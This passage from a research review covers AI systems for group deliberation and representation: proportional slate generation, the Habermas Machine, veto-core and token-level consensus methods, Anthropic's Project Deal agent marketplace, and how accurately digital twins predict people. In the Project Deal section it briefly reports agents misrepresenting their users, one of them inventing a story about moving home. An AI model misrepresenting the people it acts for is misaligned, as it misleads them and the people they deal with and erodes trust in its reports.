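Without errors, every slate satisfied exact BJR. With β and δ at 1 and γ and μ at 0.85, 45 of the 100 slates violated it, although people's average utility for their assigned statement fell by only about 5 per cent. With β and δ at 2 and γ and μ at 0.7, all 100 slates violated it and average utility was 23 per cent lower. Exact BJR is therefore easily violated, and a violation may involve only a small loss. On average, the violations were much milder than Theorem 3.2 permits. Making the errors as harmful as the limits allowed increased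 the number of violations in the smaller-error case from 45 to 68.

The researchers also tried a version that makes fewer queries. It satisfies exact BJR when the queries are perfect, but has no approximate guarantee when the model gets ratings or lengths wrong. With the smaller set of random errors, it produced 65 violations.

### Slates with a word limit

PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine, is the researchers' working version of the process. It runs on GPT-4o and needs only some text about each person and a word limit. To save money, it tries only some lengths, so it does not meet the conditions of Theorem 3.2. GPT-4o also tended to overrate short, vague statements. PROSE corrects for this by using a separate query to measure how much of the person's detail a statement contains and subtracting up to one point if it contains little.

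The researchers tested PROSE on four sets of texts. Three sets each had 80 online drug reviews. Two of these were about a contraceptive pill and one was about an obesity drug. One of the contraceptive sets had equal numbers of reviews at every rating from 1 to 10, while the other had only very low, middling and very high ratings. For all three, the slate could have up to 160 words, or two per person. The fourth set contained suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, which 41 people posted on Polis. The slate for this set could have up to 164 words.

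Four simpler methods served as baselines for PROSE. One clustered people by their texts and wrote a statement for each cluster. Another used PROSE's queries to choose five statements of any length, as in the original version of generative social choice. The last two each made a single call to GPT-4o, one with everyone's texts and the other with only the topic.

Each cell below gives the average score, from 1 to 6, for how well people's assigned statements captured their views. The percentage is the share of 100 test statements that revealed a BJR violation, adjusted for length.

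| Method | Pill, all ratings | Pill, selected ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42; 19% | 3.87; 14% | 3.39; 10% | 3.54; 5% |
| Five statements of any length | 3.05; 31% | 3.11; 34% | 3.20; 20% | 2.76; 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14; 30% | 3.28; 23% | 3.02; 17% | 2.79; 37% |
| Single call with texts | 2.76; 65% | 3.10; 36% | 2.75; 39% | 3.06; 13% |
| Single call, topic only | 2.58; 68% | 2.77; 41% | 3.15; 19% | 2.54; 32% |

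PROSE had the highest average score and the fewest violations on all four sets. Its lead in average score was statistically significant in 14 of 16 comparisons. The two exceptions were on the obesity drug set, against the five-statement method and against GPT-4o given only the topic. On that set, GPT-4o also scored higher with only the topic than with the reviews in its prompt, so a good score there may not require much information about the people concerned. The reviews came from a public 2018 dataset that may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

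The scores were moderate in absolute terms. A 3 meant the statement captured more than half of the person's details, with some omissions or contradictions, and a 4 meant it captured about two-thirds. By the evaluation's own scores, PROSE violated BJR on every set. The test statements came from those PROSE had generated during its run, so it had already had a chance to add them to its slate. A different collection of statements might have revealed more violations.

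Some PROSE slates are repetitive. On the first set of pill reviews, PROSE produced 14 statements. One said that the pill works well after initial side effects "settle down", another that it does so after they "subside", and the last was the single word "Disappointing." Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia attribute the repetition to the order in which PROSE adds statements. A long statement that suits a large group may just miss the required rating, while a short one aimed at part of the group reaches it. The process adds the short statement and sets its supporters aside. When the required rating falls, too few people remain for the long statement to be added.

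### When the same model is the judge

GPT-4o, rather than real people, scored the PROSE slates. It was given a different prompt, which told it to summarise the person's opinion, list what the statement left out or contradicted, and then give a number. PROSE had chosen its statements to maximise its own predicted scores, so the researchers didn't use those predictions. The single-call slates came without an assignment of people to statements, so the researchers used GPT-4o's scores to make one. PROSE had to keep the assignment based on its own predictions. Rematching people using GPT-4o's scores would typically have raised its average by about 15 per cent.

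Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia checked both prompts against real votes from the full Polis discussion. They used the 51 people who had voted for at least five comments by others and against at least five. Each prompt gave higher average scores to the comments a person had supported than to those the person had opposed for 43 of the 51 people (84 per cent). Across people, the correlation between the two prompts' gaps in average score was only 0.13, which the researchers took as evidence that the judge was fairly independent of PROSE.

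A weak correlation could also mean that one or both prompts measured the strength of people's preferences badly. Each prompt was wrong about eight people, and four of these were the same. If the mistakes were unrelated, we would expect about one person in common, although the numbers are too small to be sure that the mistakes are related. Any bias the two prompts share would make PROSE's slates look better than the people concerned would find them.

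All these measurements come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are well behind the best models of 2026. Chooi and colleagues tested their newer method on synthetic preferences, which can test the algorithm but not how accurately a model predicts real people's ratings. Fish and colleagues published their survey data, so anyone could repeat the test on withheld ratings with a current model. But those answers may be in a recent model's training data, so a convincing test would need new participants.

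## Agreeing on one text and bargaining for named people

A group that has to pass a motion or sign an agreement needs a single text instead of a slate. A mediator can draft that text and predict which version the members will accept, or each person's agent can bargain over the terms. If the agents bargain, the outcome may depend on how capable each one is.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately before suggesting a text. In the experiments, small groups of UK residents, usually five people, spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

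1. Each participant writes a short opinion in private.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla reads all the opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements for the group.
3. Another fine-tuned version of Chinchilla predicts how each participant would rank the candidates. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps one winner.
4. The system repeats this to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
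5. Each participant writes a private critique of the selected statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
6. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Sometimes no statement does this, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then rates each chain of victories by its narrowest majority, and a statement wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical statements do not split the vote, since a language model often writes the same thing twice.

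Each predicted ranking acts as a small simulated delegate inside a mediator. It is based on what a participant wrote and is used as their vote in an election they never see. Chooi and colleagues report that the system draws candidates in batches of 16 and shows people four winners, so predicted votes eliminate 60 of the 64 candidates before anyone reads them. But these delegates can't write or bargain, and the participants themselves vote on the finalists, so a wrong prediction may eliminate a statement someone would have liked but can't count as their endorsement of one.

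According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, this simulated election did more than any other component to win people's endorsement. The essay also argues that fairness requires the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone. If the model misread people who write in non-standard English, their predicted ballots would reflect their preferences less accurately, even though the voting rule counts all ballots equally.

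### What happened in the groups

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They trained one member of each group, who was not a professional mediator, to write group statements, and paid a bonus for every statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. The 155 outsiders who rated the statements found the machine's clearer and more informative, but not significantly better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

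Three further cohorts, totalling 1,692 participants, chose the revised statement over the first winner 64 to 68 per cent of the time. To test whether people just preferred a text they had worked on, the researchers had another cohort write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The statements that used the critiques ranked higher.

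People's own opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, and found that it rose by about eight points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not change among 372 people who read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation rather than from the use of a language model.

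The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side by converting the texts into numbers that place them between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the participants on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, compared with 20 to 26 per cent for the minority.

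In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks, without the expert evidence that such assemblies normally hear. On five questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between these shifts and the slant of the machine's statements, but the estimated link was positive and the test was too small to rule out a modest influence.

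### A veto in proportion to numbers

An average weight of 0.36 does not guarantee any particular minority a say. Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. They propose choosing the group's statement from the *proportional veto core*. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced this concept in 1981, and they extend it to unlimited sets of statements.

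Let D be a source of statements, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and let μ(S) be the probability that a statement drawn from D belongs to the set S. Among n voters, a coalition T ε-blocks a statement a if there is a set S such that

- everyone in T prefers every statement in S to a, and
- μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition ε-blocks. Raising the tolerance ε makes blocking harder. A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest ε at which no coalition can block it, so a value near 0 indicates good common ground.

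Suppose 100 people each contribute one statement about a wealth tax, and D picks one of the statements at random. Sixty of the people support the tax and forty oppose it. The supporters' statements range from uncompromising to conciliatory. Everyone ranks every statement from their own side above every statement from the other side, and the opponents agree on which of the supporters' statements are more conciliatory.

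With ε at 0, the opponents can block a statement if they all prefer more than 60 of the 100 statements to it. Their own 40 and the 21 most conciliatory statements from the other side add up to 61, so they can block the remaining 39. The supporters need more than 40 statements that they all prefer, and their own 60 are enough to block everything the opponents wrote. The winner must be one of the 21 most conciliatory statements in favour of the tax. The majority still gets its way on the tax, but the minority can rule out the versions it likes least.

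The Schulze method could instead choose the most uncompromising statement. If all the supporters liked that statement best, it would beat every other statement by 60 votes to 40. The opponents prefer the other 99 statements to it, so its critical ε is 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39.

How well a veto protects a group depends heavily on D. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99 per cent of the time and an insult to a minority the rest of the time. Any group with more than 1 per cent of the voters can block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99 per cent of the output. But a group with 40 per cent of the voters can veto at most the 40 per cent of D's output that it likes least. If D mostly produces extreme statements, the group uses up its veto on the worst of them and may have to accept one that is only slightly milder. Whoever chooses the model and the prompt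 therefore has a form of agenda control. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find D broadly acceptable. They suggest, among other options, picking a voter at random each time and having a model write from that person's perspective.

### Finding a statement nobody can block

The researchers' algorithm draws a batch of statements from D and picks a voter at random. It deletes the statement this voter likes least, then repeats with another random voter until one statement is left.

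The wealth tax example shows why this works. Suppose there are 100 statements and opponents make 40 of the 99 deletions. If the opponents can block a statement, they all prefer at least 61 others to it, so there are at most 38 that any of them would delete before it. They run out of worse statements before their 40 turns end, so one of them deletes it.

The batch size depends on ε and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the number of voters. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk, the formula gives about 10,800 statements. The simplest version compares them two at a time, which would take about 58 million comparisons. Simulated delegates could make that many, though members of the public could not, and the guarantee would then depend on the delegates' accuracy. Just 30 statements would be enough to include a suitable one with 95 per cent probability, but identifying it is difficult,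 and Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

Ordinary cases seem far easier. In their experiments, GPT-5 mini wrote statements and rankings for 100 invented Americans on each of six topics. The researchers gave the voting rules only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winner's critical ε for all 100. On abortion, a veto rule closely related to the algorithm averaged 0.0008. The Borda rule averaged 0.0075, Schulze 0.0108 and plurality 0.0865, which was worse than picking a statement at random (0.0609). A veto rule should do well on a measure designed around vetoes, so it is more useful to know that such small samples were enough. Schulze came fairly close on average, although it gives minorities no guarantee in any particular case.

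Chooi and colleagues also had GPT write a new common-ground statement. The table shows the average critical ε on abortion for the full range of invented voters and for conservatives only.

| Method | All voters | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| GPT, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| GPT, given 20 statements and the rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
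| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For conservatives, GPT did worse than chance unless it had descriptions of the voters. Abortion was the most extreme case, but on healthcare even the version given only the topic did well. The pattern still suggests that the statements a model offers as common ground suit the general public better than a group with unusual views, though no real person ranked any of these statements.

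### Building the text word by word

The Habermas Machine writes complete statements and then holds a vote on them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that this leaves too much to the model that writes the candidates, so they apply fairness to each step of the writing instead. Each participant has an agent prompted with their opinion, which scores every possible next token by how likely the agent would be to write it.

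In one test, the researchers gave a model the profile of someone who favours stricter gun laws, then changed "more strict" to "less strict" in a sentence about background checks. The profile's effect on the scores changed most at the altered word, which suggests that the agents react to the parts of a text that matter to the person they represent.

Blair and Larson use the scores in two ways. One produces a lottery over complete statements, and they require this lottery to be in the *ex-ante core*. Let N be the set of participants, and let U_i(p) be person i's expected utility from lottery p, where a statement's utility is the probability that the person's agent would write it. The lottery p is in the core if there is no coalition S and no other lottery p′ such that

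(|S|/|N|) · U_i(p′) ≥ U_i(p) for everyone in S, with a strict inequality for at least one of them.

A coalition of four people out of ten can therefore object if they would do better by controlling 40 per cent of the probability. Suppose six people give X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, and the other four have the opposite utilities. If X is certain to win, the four get 0, so they object because 40 per cent of the probability would give them an expected utility of 0.4. If X wins with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4, they already get 0.4 and have no objection. Proportional chances voting would give this same lottery. In general, a lottery is in the core if it maximises the product of everyone's expected utilities.

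The guarantee applies before the draw, so the group may still end up with a statement that four members reject. The number of possible statements is also a problem, since a text of 50 tokens has about 10¹⁵ versions even with only two options per token. Blair and Larson tested the core property on 81 artificial texts. To handle longer texts, they group tokens into blocks and consider fewer combinations, but this may exclude the statements that everyone likes best.

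The egalitarian variant produces a single statement by maximising the score of the person who likes it least. Person i's score is Σ log π_i(s_{t−1}, a_t), where a_t is the token at step t, s_{t−1} is the text before it, and π_i is the probability that person i's agent assigns to that token. Suppose the next word is either "must" or "could". One agent gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.3. At this step "could" is better, because its lowest probability is 0.3, while the lowest for "must" is 0.05. Choosing one word at a time can lead to evasive text, so the researchers use searches that look several tokens ahead or keep several drafts (beam search).

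They first tested the method on three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the person whose agent found it least likely, with lower scores being better. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's original statements. However, beam search was optimising this measure. The same Llama model also wrote the beam search statements and scored all the statements, whereas Chinchilla had written the Habermas Machine's.

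Results were less favourable in a larger comparison, in which the small model Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements. The last column gives the worst rank, out of six, that GPT-4.1 assigned on behalf of any participant.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking three tokens ahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
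| Habermas Machine, recreated with prompts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the best one scored better on all three measures than choosing token by token. The scores may reward vague writing. From the Bowling Green suggestions, beam search produced a general list of needs, such as affordable housing and better roads, with a perplexity of 3.29 (lower is better). The recreated Habermas Machine produced a statement with more specific demands, including traffic cameras and renters' rights, with a perplexity of 14.08.

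No participant rated the new statements. In a check using abortion statements, the agents' scores had a fairly low correlation with 42 people's ratings. Blair and Larson recommend using the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

### A market run by agents

These systems all use agents or predicted ballots to look for a text everyone can accept. In a negotiation, each agent instead tries to get the best terms for its own person, and part of what one side gains comes from the other.

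Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting the people they represented.

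The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants knew that only one run would count, but not which one or how the runs differed. The run that counted used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

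Agents using stronger models got better terms. In the mixed runs, people made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the price effects may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

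The people represented did not clearly notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey may have missed a modest tendency to notice, but many clearly did not.

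Instructions made less difference than the choice of model. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more or buy for significantly less, and their higher sale prices mostly reflected higher asking prices. Anthropic notes that this partly conflicts with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affect how their agents perform.

Some of the agents also misrepresented the people they acted for. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and another invented a story about moving into a new home. Of the participants, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service, but they were all volunteers who worked for the company that made the models. A less sympathetic group might have judged the agents more harshly.

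### Unequal models and equal representation

Giving every citizen one vote does not make their agents equally good at bargaining. If an agent only casts a ballot, a better model makes the ballot more accurate, but the ballot still counts once. In a negotiation, a better model also changes what other people get. For example, when a seller's agent gets a higher price for the same item, the buyer pays the difference.

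A simulated parliament in which delegates trade support across issues, as in Bostrom's moral parliament, could have the same problem. A group with 40 per cent of the seats but weaker models might trade its support on one question for too small a concession on another. The record would show that every seat had equal weight and that every delegate had agreed to the deal. The losses could also add up, because a person who loses a little in each of a hundred bargains may never see one that looks unfair.

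Project Deal is limited evidence about politics, because its agents traded cheap goods in pairs and could refuse any offer. A binding collective decision applies even to people who reject its terms, so a weak agent could do its user more harm there. But giving every group a veto might limit how much a skilful negotiator can take.

If citizens supply their own agents, those who can afford better models are likely to gain an advantage, as people do when they hire better lawyers. Organisers could remove the kind of gap Anthropic measured by requiring everyone to use the same model, but that model may still represent some people better than others. The analysis by Chen and colleagues implies that people who reveal little about themselves would usually be represented less well. A single model would also spread its biases across the whole parliament.

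Since users may not notice a disadvantage, organisers would have to measure it for them. They could copy Anthropic's design by rerunning a sample of negotiations with the models reassigned at random and comparing what each person obtained. The comparison requires a common measure of the results. In a market, organisers can use prices, but for a political bargain they would first have to find out how much each person valued every concession.

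## How closely models match individual people

Every process described so far relies on agents that can predict what the people they represent think. To test this, researchers usually give a digital twin some of a person's answers and ask it to predict others they have held back. Published results range from very good to barely better than having no information. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers score the predictions.

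### Four ways to score an agent

*Accuracy* measures how close the predictions come to the real answers. On a numerical scale, the accuracy for one answer is 1 − |a − p|/range, where a is the person's answer, p is the prediction and range is the distance between the ends of the scale. Researchers then average these scores over people and questions. They count exact matches instead if the options have no order.

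*Normalised accuracy* is the agent's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers, often two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and the agent matches 68 per cent, its normalised accuracy is 85 per cent.

Researchers calculate *correlation across people* separately for each question. It is close to 1 if the agents give higher answers for the people who gave higher answers, and 0 if the agents' answers are unrelated to the people's. If all the agents give the same answer, the correlation is undefined, so researchers count it as 0.

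The *spread ratio* is the standard deviation of the agents' answers divided by that of the people's answers. A ratio below 1 means the agents' answers vary less than the people's do.

Suppose four people answer 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. The table scores three sets of agents.

| Agents' answers | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 87.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4, 4, 5 | 75% | 1 | 1 |
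| 4, 3, 3, 2 | 75% | −1 | 1 |

The agents that always answer 3 have the highest accuracy because most people are near the middle, although these agents contain no information about any of the four people. The second set of agents is one point too high every time but puts everyone in the right order. The third set swaps the two people with distinctive views, yet it has the same accuracy and spread as the second.

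Normalising accuracy does not solve the problem, because it raises every agent's score by the same factor. If the four people reproduced their own answers with 90 per cent accuracy, the agents that always answer 3 would have a normalised accuracy of 97 per cent. The correlation reflects individual fidelity, which is how well an agent captures what sets a person apart from the average. Accuracy reflects it too if researchers also report what a constant answer would have scored.

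### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

In the best-known test (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants then completed a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

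The researchers put each interview transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer as that person. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People*, the first version of the study, used GPT-4o and reported a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. Agents given only demographic details reached about 70 per cent, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), so the interview added about 15 points. The revised version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported 83 per cent with interviews and 74 per cent with demographics, a difference of nine points.

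The latest version, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026. It also reports how simple guesses would score on the same 150 questions. The last column below shows each result divided by people's own consistency.

| Source of the answer | Exact matches (%) | Normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35 | 44 |
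| Most common answer | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographics | 60.4 | 76 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3 | 87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody gives a normalised accuracy of 75 per cent, and adding demographic details raises it by only one point. The agents given both interviews and survey answers close about two-thirds of the remaining gap to people's consistency with their own answers. This is a substantial improvement in matching individuals, though smaller than the agents' score of 92 per cent suggests.

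For 200 participants, Park and colleagues also compared each agent with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Demographic agents agreed with the generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with their own person 61 per cent. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with their own person 73 per cent.

The agents did less well in economic games, where participants decided how much money to share or whether to trust a partner. None of the agents predicted participants' choices more closely than the average choice did, and the agents given survey answers tracked differences between people less well than those given only demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An agent that bargains for someone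 may need information about that person's behavior more than about their self-image.

After designing the study and collecting its data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour. The team has not released the interviews, for privacy reasons, so other groups cannot easily check how much they overlap with the survey. By the team's own count, an interview directly states the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gives some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

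### Digital twins in new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of answers from about 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and misinformation. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions for each of the 1,784 people who took part. The table shows averages over 164 outcomes.

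| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a model hundreds of answers about a person raised its accuracy by 0.002 over giving it only demographics, a difference that could easily be chance. The correlation between the model's answers and the person's rose more but was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. Even without personal information, the model had a small positive correlation because some participants saw different versions of a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not do better overall. The correlation was lower on political questions, which a simulated delegate would mostly face.

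Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers had a narrower spread than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins differed from their own people by 0.252 on average, but from the model without personal information by only 0.175.
- Stereotyping: the twins were closer still to agents with only demographic facts, at 0.132.
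- Representation bias: the twins matched some groups of people better than others.
- Ideological bias: the twins were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins answered factual questions almost perfectly and avoided many common errors of reasoning.

Well-known experiments can hide the last distortion. People tend to keep whatever option is preselected for them. The twins reproduced this tendency in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one.

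Park and colleagues looked for similar distortions in their own agents. Basing the agents on interviews and survey answers instead of demographics raised the average spread ratio from 0.70 to 0.87 and roughly halved six other distortions, but did not reduce hyper-rationality. Unlike the trustees in Fulay and colleagues' experiment, both sets of agents showed almost no overall shift towards liberal or conservative answers.

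### The average answer and a person's departure from it

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* why studies of similar twins reach such different conclusions. They divide each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's departure from it, then divide that departure into three parts.

Suppose the driver who opposes a fuel tax rates it 10 out of 100, which is 30 points below the average rating. Perhaps 5 of those points reflect a passing mood and would disappear if someone asked her again. Another 3 may reflect a habit of rating everything low. The remaining 22 are her settled view of this tax, and a delegate's main purpose is to convey that view.

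Ahn and colleagues first reanalysed 133 of the questions from Peng and colleagues' studies. The average prediction for each question followed the average human answer fairly well (the correlation across questions was 0.774), so the twins reflected which questions people in general rate high or low. But the predicted departures from the average explained only 4.44 per cent of the variation in people's real departures. That share fell to almost nothing when the researchers swapped the predictions between participants, which shows that the predictions did contain some information about individuals.

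They also scored a method that ignores everything about the person and predicts each answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question. This method was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets they examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Of the 52 studies they reviewed that applied such language-model predictions, only six compared the predictions with individual participants' answers across several questions, and none of the six reported this comparison with the average.

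Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the data can show whether people's inconsistency leaves models little to predict. Chance changes accounted for 38.8 per cent of the variation in how people's answers departed from the average, general habits such as giving low ratings for 6.4 per cent, and settled views on particular questions for 54.8 per cent. A person's own earlier answer recovered 58 per cent of the variation in settled views, while GPT-4.1-mini recovered about 10 per cent.

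The personal records held more information than the models used. In the data from Peng and colleagues' studies, ridge regression, a standard statistical method, used the same records to explain 9 per cent of the differences between participants' answers, about twice as much as GPT-4.1. The comparison somewhat favours ridge regression, because it could learn from other participants' answers to each question and GPT-4.1 could not.

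The same analysis explains why two research groups disagreed. Toubia and colleagues, who created Twin-2K-500, reported a normalised accuracy of 88 per cent and judged their twins a success. Peng and colleagues used twins of the same people and judged them poor. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first result, the twins reached 89.0 per cent and the average answer reached 92.6 per cent.

### Household facts and personality questionnaires

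In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. For each of 500 people, they gave the models up to 766 answers and had them predict 183 others. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, from Gemma 4. The best correlation was 0.590, from Qwen 3, which is three times the correlation in Peng and colleagues' studies.

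The difference probably comes more from the questions than from the models. Only seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Most were about topics such as work, housing, income and migration, where one fact often implies another. A model can infer many answers about employment from the fact that someone has retired, but much less about that person's view of a new tax.

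Results on psychological questions are closer to those of Peng and colleagues. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. One task was to decide whether to accept a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own. About 45 per cent of people typically refuse, but twins on five of the six models refused less than 10 per cent of the time.

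Zhang and Ma also simulated people who had answered surveys at several points during the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and describing current events made little difference to how well they predicted the answers. A delegate may therefore need new information from the person, as well as the latest news, to keep up with changes in that person's views.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models complete a personality questionnaire for 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. The models were GPT-4 and three small open-weight ones, including Gemma, and all four are far behind current models. For openness to experience, Gemma's average error was 0.49 points with a user's posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error was 0.50, but its error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open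 quarter. Stojanov (2026), in *Do participant-matched LLM personas approximate human survey data?*, had ChatGPT adopt personas based on participants in a survey of 91 psychological traits and attitudes. Ahn and colleagues report that the average correlations in that study ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, depending on the persona.

### What makes an agent more like its person

More information about a person improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. The remaining pieces still touched on many subjects, so a 24-minute interview might not do as well. Interviews worked better than survey answers for questions about work, religion and well-being, but worse for attitudes. Wang (2026) found that structured interviews about personality also made agents less alike, bringing the variety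 of their answers closer to that of real people's.

The relevance of the information a model receives matters at least as much as the quantity. In Zhang and Ma's tests, twins predicted personality answers almost as well from a selection of relevant information as from everything available. They did considerably worse with only demographics or unrelated tasks. Ahn and colleagues found a larger contrast in Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about support for particular policies, the model's predictions of settled views explained 13.4 per cent of the variation in departures from the average. On 29 other questions, they explained 0.4 per cent, although people's views on those questions were nearly as stable. The researchers could not tell whether the personal records lacked information relevant to those 29 questions or the model failed to use it.

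Summaries can lose information. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave the models either a person's original questions and answers or a written portrait based on them. One woman had chosen the lowest of six options, "does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take up her attention. Her portrait said only that she does not get annoyed. Using the original answers instead of portraits raised average accuracy by 6 to 7 points for two of the models and by less than a point for the third, although correlations barely changed. In Park and colleagues' study, turning interviews into bullet points lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. A delegate that works from notes, as Habermolt's agents do, could easily keep the person's exact answers alongside them. Letting the models reason before answering raised the correlation slightly in Kinzinger and Hartmann's study, by 0.04 on average.

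The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on other participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, which was higher than Claude Opus 5.5 achieved without such training. When they trained it with demographics alone, it reached only 62.2 per cent.

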